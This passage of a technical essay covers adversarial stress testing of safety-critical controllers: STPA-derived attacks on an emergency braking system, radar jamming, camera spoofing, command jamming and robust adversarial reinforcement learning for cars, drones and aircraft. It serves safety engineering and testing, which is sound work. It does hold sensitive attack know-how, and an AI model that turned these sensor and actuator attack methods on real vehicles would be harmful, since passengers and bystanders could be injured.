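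The braking policy could have the same kind of filter. Let h be the gap minus the stopping distance, and let α be 2 per second, an illustrative value. At speed v, the condition requires a deceleration of at least 8 × (1 − 2h / v) metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, this is 0 at a gap of 35 metres, 4 at 30 metres and 8 at 25 metres. At a gap of 30 metres, the filter would raise a policy output of 3 to 4 and leave an output of 6 unchanged.

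The filter is a written algorithm, so an analyst can examine it in the usual way, and the tables by Hobbs and colleagues cover it in more detail than the network. They give one reason the network might send an unsafe command, which is that its training did not consider the safety constraints, and they derive five requirements for its output. They derive 16 requirements for the filter's output, and the causes they list for its unsafe commands include a speed in feet per second where the next component expects knots, a calculation that takes too long, and a pilot who switches the filter on when the aircraft is already too close.

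An envelope protection monitor and a safety pilot back up the filter. The monitor hands control to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on values such as speed or angle of attack, and the pilot can take over at any time. The analysis showed that the design needed more signals between these parts, including reports to the crew on the state of the network. It also identified turbulent air behind the lead aircraft as a danger that the filter does not cover and the pilot has to watch for.

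A filter can fail if its limits or the measurements it receives are wrong. In the flight test design, the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position report. Hobbs and colleagues recognise that an error in this report could cause the network and the filter to produce a dangerous command together. The braking filter has the same weakness. At 20 metres per second with a true gap of 25 metres, if the measured gap is 6 metres too long, the filter requires a deceleration of only 3.2 metres per second squared instead of 8. The policy receives the same reading, so it may not request harder braking either.

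For the flight test, Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot, who can compare the instruments with the view from the cockpit. They also assume that nobody interferes with the test. An operational wingman would have no pilot on board and might face an opponent who interferes, so its designers would need another independent way to measure its distance from the lead aircraft.

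## Selecting critical signals and defining the adversary

The wingman's position report was an obvious concern because three parts of the design relied on it. In most analyses, no single signal stands out so clearly. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, notes that an STPA can produce hundreds or thousands of UCAs and loss scenarios and the method has no procedure for ranking them. A tester who wants to disturb signals in simulation needs a ranking, because each extra signal multiplies the number of combinations to try.

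### Severity and risk scores

Severity is easier to rank. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson recommended that stakeholders rank the losses and that each hazard take its severity from the losses it can lead to. In the braking example, this does not distinguish H-1 from H-2, because both can lead to both losses. Impact speed is a more useful measure for a tester. If the camera gap, the on/off setting or the braking command is missing, the car hits the obstacle at the full 20 metres per second. If the radar gap is 15 metres too long, the car hits it at about 8.9 metres per second, with a fifth of the energy. A tester who considered only severity would therefore start by deleting messages.

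Berger describes a score that adds other considerations, the Risk Priority Number (RPN). The analyst first scores each UCA and then each loss scenario that leads to it:

RPN(UCA) = severity × time to respond × knowledge of the UCA

RPN(scenario) = RPN(UCA) × likelihood × knowledge of the scenario

Each factor runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means a severe loss, very little time to respond, poor knowledge or a frequent event. Giving poor knowledge a high score is sensible because it keeps a badly understood scenario from dropping off the list.

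Suppose an analyst gives UCA-1, the withheld braking command, a score of 5 × 5 × 2 = 50. For low sun blinding the camera (LS-2), the analyst chooses a likelihood of 3 and a knowledge score of 2, which gives 50 × 3 × 2 = 300. For the controller that restarts with automatic braking off (LS-5), the analyst chooses 2 and 4, which gives 50 × 2 × 4 = 400. A colleague who gives the restart a likelihood of 1 would get 200 and rank it below LS-2. Multiplying the scores also treats a 4 as twice as bad as a 2, which the scale doesn't justify.

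Berger recommends using the first score to drop minor UCAs before step 4, with system experts closely involved. This risks discarding a UCA before the analyst has looked for its causes. Berger also found that scoring shifted the work to estimating the factors without reducing it, although the ranking helped engineers when they later used the results in design.

Leveson objects to the likelihood factor. Past failure rates are a poor guide to a new design, and software has no failure rate, so analysts leave such causes out or make up probabilities "out of thin air". The official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the displays had backup hardware and the developers had written the software rigorously. Backup hardware does not help if both copies have the same design error, and rigorous programming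 does not correct a wrong requirement. Leveson reports that an STPA of the helicopter found realistic scenarios for every failure rated improbable in the assessment. These accounts come from the method's developer, but the argument about software does not depend on them.

Instead of estimating probability, Leveson proposes judging how strongly the design controls each cause. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised, turns this judgment into a score. It gives 3 points for a design change that makes the cause rarer, 2 for detecting the cause and responding to it, and 1 for training or procedures. A cause with all three kinds of protection scores 6, and a cause that the design eliminates is no longer scored. The thesis uses the Boeing 787 battery as its example of a misleading probability. The battery caught fire twice in 2013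 within 52,000 flight hours, almost 400 times the predicted rate.

The thesis then matches each score to a military probability category, so that a 6 counts as "improbable". The score was meant to avoid claims about probability, and it is a weak basis for them because it records which kinds of protection exist, not whether they work. A high score is therefore a poor reason to leave a signal out of the disturbance simulations, since engineers run them partly to find out whether the protection works.

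### How much disturbance the car can absorb

A safety margin, the largest disturbance a system can take before a hazard occurs, needs no probability. Suppose the designers of the braking system halve its allowance for delay from half a second to a quarter, to make unnecessary hard braking less common. At 20 metres per second the controller now requests full braking at a measured gap of 30 metres instead of 35. The car still needs 25 metres to stop, so it has 5 metres to spare. All the figures are illustrative, and each of these disturbances causes a collision by itself:

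- The measured gap is more than 5 metres too long.
- The measured gap arrives more than 0.25 seconds late, during which the car travels more than 5 metres.
- The brakes lose more than one sixth of their power. To stop within 30 metres, the car has to slow at 20² / (2 × 30), or about 6.7 metres per second squared, which is five sixths of 8.

As with the 35-metre rule, smaller disturbances can add up. If the measured gap is 3 metres too long and arrives 0.15 seconds late, each error reduces the distance left for braking by 3 metres. Either error alone would be harmless, but together they leave 24 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 24), or 4 metres per second.

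Risk tables tend to obscure hazards that arise from several losses together. Leveson gives the example of a helicopter crew in poor visibility who lose their altitude, heading or airspeed readings. An assessor who considers each loss separately may rate it as minor, although losing several readings together could cause a crash.

Metres of lost gap give the analyst a common unit for disturbances that otherwise have nothing in common. With b metres of error and d seconds of delay in the measured gap, as before, and a fraction p of braking power lost, the car stops in time as long as:

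b + 20d + 25p / (1 − p) ≤ 5

An error in the measured speed also uses up the margin, because the controller decides when to brake based on that speed. The table compares disturbances of a size the car might meet on an ordinary day.

| Disturbance | Collision if larger than | Everyday size | Margin used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap too long | 5 m | 3 m | 3.0 m |
| Measured gap late | 0.25 s | 0.15 s | 3.0 m |
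| Loss of braking power | 1/6 | 1/20 | 1.3 m |
| Measured speed too low | 1.9 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m |

At these sizes, a combination of disturbances exceeds 5 metres only if it includes both the error and the delay in the measured gap. The measured gap is therefore the critical signal, and a tester with little time should disturb it first. This order depends on which disturbance sizes are considered plausible. A damaged sensor that reports 15 metres per second instead of 20, as in LS-4, would use up about 12 metres and make the speed signal critical too. Sensor specifications, fault records and knowledge of what an attacker can reach help to set these sizes, but setting them still requires judgement.

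If a system is too complicated for a formula, a simulator can measure the margin. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) uses signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. This logic gives each run a number called robustness, which is positive if the run met the requirement with some margin and negative if it violated it. For H-1, the robustness could be the smallest value of "gap minus stopping distance" during the run. It is 5 metres with correct signals, 2 metres with the range error alone, and −1 metre with the error and the delay together.

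A margin is useful only if a system that survives a large disturbance also survives smaller ones. The written controller meets this condition, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports experiments on eight driving systems in which passing a critical test did not guarantee passing an easier one. A tester of a learned braking policy therefore can't try only the largest range error and assume that smaller errors are safe.

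### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for dangerous combinations by trial and error. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure, and demonstrates it on a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The searcher is a reinforcement learning agent that knows nothing about the inside of the system. At each step it chooses a disturbance, and the simulator reports how likely that disturbance was and whether the system has failed. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

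maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulation, a is the disturbance, P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of failures, such as every state in which H-1 holds. The agent receives a penalty if a run ends without a failure. The designers can make the penalty smaller for a near miss, so that the agent also learns from those runs.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than a tree search did, and the failures it found were more likely to occur. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another. An engineer could use it to find crashes that happen under the 30-metre braking rule but not under the older 35-metre rule.

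The search also works for combinations of accidents and attacks. In *AST-SafeSec* (Kaloudi and Li, 2023), an agent added attacks to the random sensor faults of a simulated autonomous vehicle and found an incident that arose from the two together.

But "most likely" again requires probabilities. Suppose a tester models the range error and the delay as independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 metres and 0.05 seconds. The most likely way to use up the 5-metre margin is then a range error of 4 metres with a delay of 0.05 seconds. If the tester doubles the delay's standard deviation to 0.1 seconds, the most likely combination becomes 2.5 metres and 0.125 seconds. Leveson's objection applies here too, because someone has to supply these standard deviations. They can come from measurements for range errors, but no such measurements exist for an attacker's choices, so a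 size limit is easier to defend there than a probability.

Simulation can require a lot of compute, and its results can be wrong. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first finds failures in a simplified simulator that needs less compute, then uses them to guide the search in a detailed one, which reduces the number of detailed simulation steps. Yet a crash in a simplified simulator may not occur in the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a small number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions. Across driving and robot tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other baselines.

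### Five choices that define an adversary

A loss scenario such as "the measured gap arrives late" is still too vague to run. To make it an adversary, the tester has to fix five things: the signal, the kind of change, the size limit, the timing and the objective. An adversary for the measured gap could look like this, with illustrative values:

- Signal: the measured gap between the range sensor and the brake controller.
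- Kind of change: an added error and a delay.
- Size limit: an error of at most 3 metres in either direction and a delay of at most 0.15 seconds.
- Timing: from the moment the true gap falls below 60 metres until the car stops.
- Objective: to make the true gap shorter than the stopping distance (H-1).

STPA supplies much of the adversary's definition. The control structure and the loss scenario identify the signal the adversary targets, and the hazard determines the adversary's objective. STPA does not provide a limit on how much the adversary can change the signal, so that limit has to come from measurements or from knowledge of attackers.

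The tester can use the context of the UCA to choose the timing. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) did this for faults in driving software. The researchers used context tables for commands to accelerate and decelerate, with variables such as the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and injected a fault when the simulated car entered a hazardous context. They did this because the search space is large, and faults injected at random may take a long time to cause anything of interest.

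The type of UCA suggests the kind of change. The table pairs the two based on the definitions of the UCA types, not on an established scheme.

| Type of UCA | Change to try first | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Drop messages | Delete the camera gap |
| Given when hazardous | Insert false data | Report an obstacle 20 m ahead on an empty road |
| Too early or too late | Delay messages or change their order | Deliver the measured gap 0.15 s late |
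| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Cut a signal off or repeat its last value | Repeat the last gap after the obstacle has left the lane |
| Too weak or too strong | Scale the value | Reduce the requested deceleration by a tenth |

The table is only a starting point, because one kind of change can cause several types of UCA. In LS-1, the radar reports a false distance, which causes late braking. A tester who tried only delays to produce late braking would miss this scenario.

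The adversary can be a fixed list of disturbances or a learned policy that reacts to what happens. Qin and colleagues show the difference in a grid game in which a pursuer traps its target by moving up three times and left twice. If the target starts in another corner, the same five moves fail, while a trained pursuer can still reach it. They derive the pursuer's reward from the formal requirement the target must meet and the rules the pursuer must obey, so they don't have to design it by hand. A fixed list is easier to repeat exactly, which is useful for checking that a repair has worked.

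### Disturbing observations, actions and timing

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy π receives the true state s and takes action a with probability π(a | s). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). An adversary can interfere at several points, and each gives a different problem.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model an adversary that alters the policy's observations, and call the problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), chosen from a permitted set B(s). The policy acts on the false state, but the environment evolves from the true one. For a car 29 metres from an obstacle, an error limit of 3 metres makes B(s) the set of readings from 26 to 32 metres. If the adversary reports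 32 metres, the controller does not brake.

The value of a state under the strongest adversary is:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

R is the reward for the step, and γ discounts later rewards as before. The adversary picks the permitted reading ŝ that leads to the lowest total reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, applying this equation repeatedly converges on one answer. A tester can therefore calculate the policy's worst-case total reward under this adversary if the problem is small enough.

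A policy that is best with correct signals may be a bad choice when the signals are false. In their three-state example, such a policy receives no reward once the adversary misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random still receives some.

Their analysis assumes that the false reading depends only on the current state. A delayed reading depends on an earlier reading, so a tester must add recent readings to the state to include delays.

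An adversary on actions changes the command on its way to the process but leaves the observation unchanged. In the same notation, the policy chooses a, the adversary substitutes â from a permitted set C(s, a), and the next state is drawn from p(s′ | s, â). For brakes that may lose up to 5% of their power, C(s, a) contains every deceleration from 95% to 100% of the request. The policy still receives the true gap, so it may detect that the car is slowing too little, but it can't request more braking if it has already requested the maximum. Modeling a wet road requires a third type of adversary, which changes p itself.

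An adversary on timing decides only when messages get through. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, trained one to jam the link between a controller and its actuator. At each decision it chooses a jam duration, which may be zero, and during a jam the actuator keeps applying the last command it received. Its reward for each step is:

±1 + V / V_scale − w × (average jam / longest jam)² + crash bonus

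In this formula, V is a Lyapunov function, which is zero when the system is balanced and grows as the system moves away from balance. The first term is +1 if V has risen and −1 otherwise, V_scale is a constant, and w sets the penalty for jamming. The adversary therefore learns to cause a crash with as little jamming as possible.

Haroon and colleagues tested the adversary on a simulated pendulum, a cart that balances a pole and a quadcopter restricted to two dimensions. Each system had four controllers, one conventional and three learned. The adversary caused a crash in every episode with every controller. A simpler jammer, which acted whenever it predicted that V would rise in the next step, failed against the quadcopter's conventional controller in 42% of episodes. Jamming at regular intervals failed against the pendulum's conventional controller in 97% of episodes. On the pendulum, however,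 the simpler jammer needed about as much jamming time per crash as the adversary.

They also derive a minimum number of blocked time steps, N, that any jammer needs for a crash:

N ≥ log(V_crit / V₀) / (2 log G)

V₀ is the starting value of V, V_crit is the value at which the system leaves its safe region, and G is the most that the distance from balance can grow in one step while the command is frozen. The formula gives a safety margin in lost messages, which an engineer can calculate before running any simulation. For the cart, the margin is 3 steps. In the simulations, a single jam that started immediately had to last 30 steps to crash the cart in at least 95% of episodes, so the formula gives only a lower bound. It also assumes a simplified, linear model of the system.

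In the car example, the harm a jam causes depends on its timing. If a 0.3-second jam blocks the braking command just as the gap reaches 30 metres, the brakes stay off for another 6 metres and the car hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second. The same jam would be harmless half a second earlier, when there is no important command to block, or half a second later, when the brakes would keep applying the last command, which was full braking.

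### Sensor attacks on emergency braking

Shimizu and colleagues derived simulated sensor attacks from an STPA of their emergency braking system. They wrote five safety constraints and found 21 UCAs (14 related to emergency braking) and 15 hazard scenarios. They sorted known sensor attacks into 11 types by effect and matched them to the hazard scenarios, which gave 102 attack scenarios. One hazard scenario, in which braking fails because a sensor fails, led to one attack that jams the radar and another that puts a printed pattern in front of the camera.

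Their simulator calculates the braking command twice, once from the sensor readings and once from the true positions and speeds of the objects. If the two commands differ, the constraint on braking has been violated. The simulator can also place an attack in any of 278 variations of the driving situations that Japanese and European safety ratings use.

For their main experiment, Shimizu and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind parked vehicles while a car travels at 25 kilometres per hour. A jammer ahead of the car interferes with the radar, which is the braking system's only sensor. The researchers varied the jammer's position and signal strength and recorded whether the car hit the pedestrian. A stronger or closer jammer caused more crashes. They present this expected result as a check on the simulator, but the boundary between "safe" and "crash" also gives testers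 the margin they need to set a size limit.

They then placed the jammer 30 metres away and added the camera. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian only when the distance was close to zero, and it crashed. With both sensors, it stopped in time. The benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors. Their software could act on the camera's detection alone, but the software in the braking example reports an obstacle only if both sensors detect it. Jamming the radar would therefore prevent that car from braking, even if its camera detected the obstacle.

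A third experiment varied how many detections the software needs before it accepts an object as real. Requiring 2 detections out of 2 led to fewer crashes under jamming than requiring 9 out of 12, which takes longer. However, the quicker rule sometimes made the vehicle brake too soon, so the designers had to choose between late and unnecessary braking, as they did throughout the example.

The study gives a complete route from a hazard to a simulated attack. It does not show that STPA picked the most important attacks, because all three experiments used radar jamming in one driving situation, and Shimizu and colleagues did not rank the 102 scenarios. They also varied the attack over a grid of fixed settings rather than searching for the worst timing.

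### Why an unlimited adversary teaches nothing

An adversary without limits can always make the system fail, so the failure doesn't show whether the system is flawed. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become trivial if the adversary may report any state. Qin and colleagues make the same point about traffic. If the car ahead may drive backwards on a motorway, it can cause a collision with any car behind it, however well that car drives. They therefore give each adversary rules, such as a maximum speed, and count only the violations that occur while the adversary obeys them.

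The damage is greater in training. A policy learns from the difference in reward between better and worse actions. If the adversary can report an empty road whenever an obstacle is ahead, the policy learns no difference in reward between braking and not braking. It can then only ignore the reading and either always brake (H-2) or never brake (H-1).

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed limit is also a poor solution, because the same disturbance can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. In their example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, it can recover even if the adversary hides nearly everything it sees. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible, however much the agent trains. If the attack is weak enough to let the agent cross, the agent learns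 little from it elsewhere.

They let the strength vary and require every attack to leave part of the task achievable. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. An attack is α-reward-preserving if:

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α × [Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

Q_normal is the value without an attack, and Q_worst is the value under the strongest permitted attack. If Q_normal is 100, Q_worst is 0 and α is 0.3, the attack must leave a value of at least 30 achievable. To apply the rule, Schott and colleagues separate the direction of a disturbance from its size. The adversary picks the direction, and a neural network sets the size by estimating how much reward would remain. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

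For the braking policy, an analyst can work out a limit directly. Suppose that the policy either brakes fully or not at all, that a car is following, and that the measured gap may be b metres wrong in either direction and up to d seconds late. Braking must start at a true gap of at least 25 metres to avoid H-1, and of no more than 35 metres to avoid H-2. If the policy brakes at a measured gap of T metres, it needs T − b − 20d ≥ 25 and T + b ≤ 35. Such a T exists only if:

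2b + 20d ≤ 10

An error of 3 metres and a delay of 0.15 seconds give a sum of 9, so the task is still achievable. The rule that brakes at 30 metres fails against this adversary, but a rule that brakes at 31 or 32 metres works, and training could find it. With an error of 6 metres, the sum is at least 12 and no braking distance works.

A real attacker has no reason to stay within a disturbance limit chosen to suit training, so the tests need the largest plausible disturbance, even if it makes the task impossible. If the 15-metre error of LS-1 is plausible, this policy cannot learn to avoid both hazards from the measured gap alone. The designers must then add another way to measure the distance or let the car brake gently from further away.

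## Choosing the agents and training them against the adversary

In the braking example, the brake controller is the adversary's obvious opponent. The driver is another possible opponent, because the driver can also brake, and so is the software that combines the radar and camera readings, because it could detect when they disagree. Turning every box of a large control structure into a learning agent would make training slow and unstable, so most boxes have to stay part of the simulated world. STPA has no step for choosing which boxes become agents, and there seems to be no published rule for it, but the list of UCAs and the control structure suggest one.

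### Which controllers become agents

The controller that issues the UCA comes first. In the example, that is the brake controller for all seven UCAs.

The analyst next identifies controllers that could correct the unsafe command in time. This means looking for other arrows that lead to the same process and for controllers higher up, then checking that each controller has feedback that would reveal the problem. For UCA-1, the withheld braking command, the driver has a pedal and a view of the road but may react too late. A driver who takes one second to react travels 20 metres in that second, and so has to notice the obstacle at 45 metres to start braking at 25. A driver who notices it only at 30 metres, when the controller should have braked, starts braking at 10 metres and hits the obstacle at about 15.5 metres per second. For UCA-2, braking hard on an empty road, the driver can't use the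 pedal to correct the command, because the brakes follow whichever request is harder.

The combining software sends feedback but no commands, so a search limited to controllers would miss it. However, it is the only part of the car that receives both gap readings, so it could catch a false one before the brake controller acts on it. An analyst should consider it too, and treat its choice of which reading to report as a decision.

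The last group consists of controllers whose commands can conflict with the unsafe command. In the car that Gautham and colleagues analysed, for example, the speed controller may keep accelerating during emergency braking if it has not yet read a status value. Each command can be reasonable given the information its controller has. If the tester left the speed controller out of the simulation, an adversary could delay that status value for any length of time without ever causing the crash.

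### Which agents should learn

An agent's policy can stay fixed while the adversary trains. If engineers want to know how a finished system fails, every agent should stay fixed, because a system that adapts during the test is no longer the one they will deploy. Fixed agents behave like part of the simulated world, so the adversary can learn with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The simulated driver should also stay fixed during training. If it learned alongside the brake controller, it might come to react in a tenth of a second, and the controller would then learn to leave some obstacles to the driver, even though real drivers react more slowly. A safer choice is a hand-written model that is based on measured reaction times, varies from run to run, and sometimes does nothing.

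A controller with a written algorithm cannot be trained, but engineers can change one of its settings, such as the distance at which it brakes, and repeat the test.

That leaves the learned policies that engineers are free to change. Training these is worthwhile only if the adversary is limited enough that the policies can succeed. Afterwards, the engineers should freeze the policies and train a new adversary from scratch for the final test, because the policies may have adapted to the old adversary's particular behavior.

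### The game and the training loop

With n protected agents, the training problem is:

max over π₁, …, πₙ of min over ν in V of E[r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …]

Here π₁ to πₙ are the agents' policies, ν is the adversary, and V is the set of adversaries that obey the limits on signal, size and timing. E is the expected value, and the sum is the discounted reward. For any set of policies, the adversary looks for the permitted disturbance that lowers the expected reward most. The agents look for the policies with the highest worst-case expected reward.

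Engineers can solve this exactly only for small problems. For larger ones they alternate:

1. Train the agents without an adversary until they can do the task.
2. Freeze the agents and train the adversary to lower their reward.
3. Freeze the adversary and train the agents against it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither side improves.

This loop can repeat without the policy improving. Suppose the braking policy starts by braking at a measured gap of 30 metres. The adversary learns to make the reading 3 metres too long and 0.15 seconds late, so the car brakes at a true gap of 24 metres and H-1 occurs. Further training moves the policy's braking point to a measured 34 metres. The adversary then makes the reading 3 metres too short, so the car brakes at a true gap of 37 metres, which is H-2 if another car is following. The policy returns to 30 metres, and the cycle repeats. Keeping a population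 of adversaries can prevent this. If the engineers store the old adversaries and draw one at random for each run, the policy has to handle both long and short readings in the same round of training.

### Why both hazards belong in the reward

To withstand a reading that is 3 metres too long and 0.15 seconds late, the car has to brake at a measured gap of 31 metres instead of 30, which makes it more likely to brake too early. The table shows the true gap at which braking starts under the adversary's worst attack in each direction, and how often the car would brake too late or too early in ordinary driving. The rates for ordinary driving are based on normally distributed range errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a delay of 0.15 seconds for late braking and no delay for early braking. All the figures are illustrative.

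| Measured gap that triggers braking | Latest braking under the adversary | Earliest braking under the adversary | Approaches with late braking (H-1) | Approaches with early braking (H-2 if a car follows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 24 m, too late | 33 m | 15.9% | 0.6% |
| 31 m | 25 m | 34 m | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 32 m | 26 m | 35 m | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 33 m | 27 m | 36 m, too early | 0.6% | 15.9% |

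Moving the trigger from 30 to 31 metres cuts late braking by more than half but makes early braking nearly four times as common. The reward therefore has to penalise H-2 as well as H-1.

The relative size of the two penalties matters too. If the penalty for H-1 were ten times the penalty for H-2, a policy trained on these ordinary errors would score better at 33 metres than at 32, and it would brake too early in about one approach in six. The stakeholders who ranked the losses should therefore help set the penalties.

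### Training against the car ahead

The alternating loop dates from 2017, when researchers introduced it as robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). The adversary was a second learned policy that pushed the agent off balance to make up for errors in the simulator. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Nair and Althoff, later applied the loop to a braking system similar to the one in the example. The simulated car follows another along a straight 600-metre lane. The adversary controls how the car ahead drives, so it disturbs the surroundings rather than the signals. The car ahead always starts at least a safe distance away, so that no run begins with an unavoidable crash.

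They first trained the braking policy alone for 200,000 steps, because it learned more slowly if the adversary interfered too early. Then they updated the policy ten times for every update of the adversary. They also tried a different opponent, a falsifier, which searches for violations of a written requirement, in this case never to collide or drive backwards. The falsifier samples many behaviours for the car ahead, keeps those that come closest to a violation, and samples again around them. Every ten rounds it supplied ten dangerous behaviours, from which the simulator drew at random.

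Wang and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and tested them on 28,037 behaviours recorded on German motorways. They repeated the experiment with an adaptive cruise control system.

| Training | Braking system: runs with a collision | Cruise control: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| RARL | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Falsifier | 0.015% | 0% |

For the braking system, collisions fell from almost 1,300 to about four. But the system's reward was −1 for a collision or for driving backwards and 0 for everything else, so a car that stopped permanently would have earned the maximum reward. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the policies braked unnecessarily. The cruise control's result is better evidence because its reward penalised driving more slowly than the car ahead, although its collisions were rare to begin with.

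They explain the falsifier's advantage by saying that a learned adversary looks for low rewards, which need not mean danger. That can't fully explain the result for the braking system, where only collisions and reversing lowered the reward. Another likely reason is that the falsifier measures how close each run came to a violation, while the learned adversary gets no feedback from a near miss. It therefore has less to learn from as the policy improves and crashes become rare.

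### An adversary with its own reward

The explanation fits better when an agent's reward covers more than safety. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a car to turn left across oncoming traffic, with a reward that rises with speed and falls by 1 for a collision. An adversary trained to minimise this reward might only slow the car down, so they rewarded the adversary only for collisions.

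At each step, the adversary picks a target acceleration for the car. A second procedure then searches for a small change to the car's observations, such as the observed speed of a nearby vehicle, that makes the driving policy choose an acceleration close to the target. The adversary learns to plan over many steps, because several small errors in a row can cause a crash that no single one would. The driving policy trains under two constraints. When the observations are correct, it must avoid actions that the adversary rates as likely to end in a collision. Its actions must also change little when the observations are altered.

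The table gives the share of turns completed without a collision. "Standard" is a common reinforcement learning algorithm without adversarial training, and DARRL is an earlier method that trains against an adversary looking only one step ahead. The size limit applies to each observed value.

| Size limit | Standard | DARRL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
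| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

Against the strongest attack, the new method beats DARRL by 19 percentage points, which Fan and colleagues report as a relative gain of 27.9%. Under the weakest attack, it does slightly worse than the standard algorithm. The cautious policy was only slightly slower, averaging 12.6 metres per second without an attack compared with 13.1.

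Both adversarially trained methods in the table did better at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because an adversary with the larger limit can do everything that one with the smaller limit can. Unless the policies for the two limits came from separate training runs, the attacker at 0.05 must have failed to find the most damaging attacks available to it. The success rates may therefore overstate how robust the policies are, especially because the researchers designed the attacker themselves.

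Once the adversary has a separate reward and stops minimising the agents' reward, the formula above no longer describes the game exactly, and a policy that withstands attempts to cause collisions may still face a worse case of some other kind. One way to address this with STPA is to train one adversary per hazard. In the braking example, the adversary for H-1 would lengthen and delay the measured gap, and the adversary for H-2 would shorten it.

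### Paying for faults and repairs

An adversary can also choose which parts of a system break. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Design of Complex Systems* (Grimstad and Morozov, 2023) proposes a game between a red agent that activates faults and a green agent that makes repairs, which take time to work. The example is a computer with a power supply, two processors and three memory units, one of which is a shared spare. A fault tree shows which combinations of faults stop the computer. The red agent moves first and wins if the computer stops, and the green agent wins if it is still running after 50 actions.

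Both agents have limited resources. A fault uses up an amount of the red agent's resources inversely proportional to the fault's probability, so that the agent can't keep winning with a rare catastrophe and has to look for combinations of faults. A repair uses up the green agent's resources according to how expensive it is, whatever the fault's probability.

The red agent's penalty for combining faults is low relative to how rarely they occur together. Suppose a fault with a probability of 0.1 carries a penalty of 10 and one with a probability of 0.01 carries a penalty of 100. Two independent faults with a probability of 0.1 carry a total penalty of 20, although they coincide with a probability of 0.01, the same as the single fault with a penalty of 100. If designers want the penalty to track probability, they can use the negative logarithm of the probability, which gives both options the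 same penalty. However, the lower penalty for combinations suits a search for weaknesses that engineers would have trouble finding themselves.

Grimstad and Morozov present the game as a concept, without results from trained agents, and they think it may suit malicious attacks better than random faults. The game is built from a fault tree, so it contains only the failures somebody put in the tree. An analyst could replace those failures with loss scenarios from STPA. The red agent could then make a lorry behind the obstacle return the stronger echo (LS-1), a scenario in which nothing breaks. The green agent would act as the controllers that can correct an unsafe command.

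*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) trains an agent of this correcting kind, a small neural network called a monitor that sits between a simulated drone's flight policy and its motors. An attacker overwrites the policy's commands for pitch, roll, thrust or overall speed. The monitor estimates the command that the policy intended and sends that on, whereas the safety filter on the wingman aircraft enforced written limits. A teacher version of the monitor trains with full information about the attack. A student version then learns to imitate the teacher using data from the drone's last 80 time steps, because a real drone would have no information about which command an attacker had changed.

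With one command corrupted, the drone with the monitor completed 95% of its missions on average. A policy without the monitor completed 40.5%, and ARMOR, a method designed for false sensor readings, completed about 50%. With all four commands corrupted, the drone with the monitor completed 67%, and the other two failed every mission.

The attacks came from fixed ranges, so no adversary was searching for the monitor's weak points. When the training attacks covered only the overall speed command, the drone completed 96% of missions under attacks on thrust but 44% under attacks on pitch. An analyst who forgot one signal could therefore leave a large gap in the training. The monitor also adds a signal, the corrected command on its way to the motors. Salehi and Pattabiraman argue that the monitor's position leaves an attacker less time to tamper, but the new signal still belongs in the control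 structure and on the list of signals to disturb.

### Learning which agent to attack

Engineers can let the adversary choose which agents malfunction instead of naming them in advance. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of agents that share a reward. A learned program called the Switcher observes the team and decides at each step whether an agent malfunctions, and which one. The faulty agent then acts at random or in the most harmful way it can, and the other agents learn to compensate.

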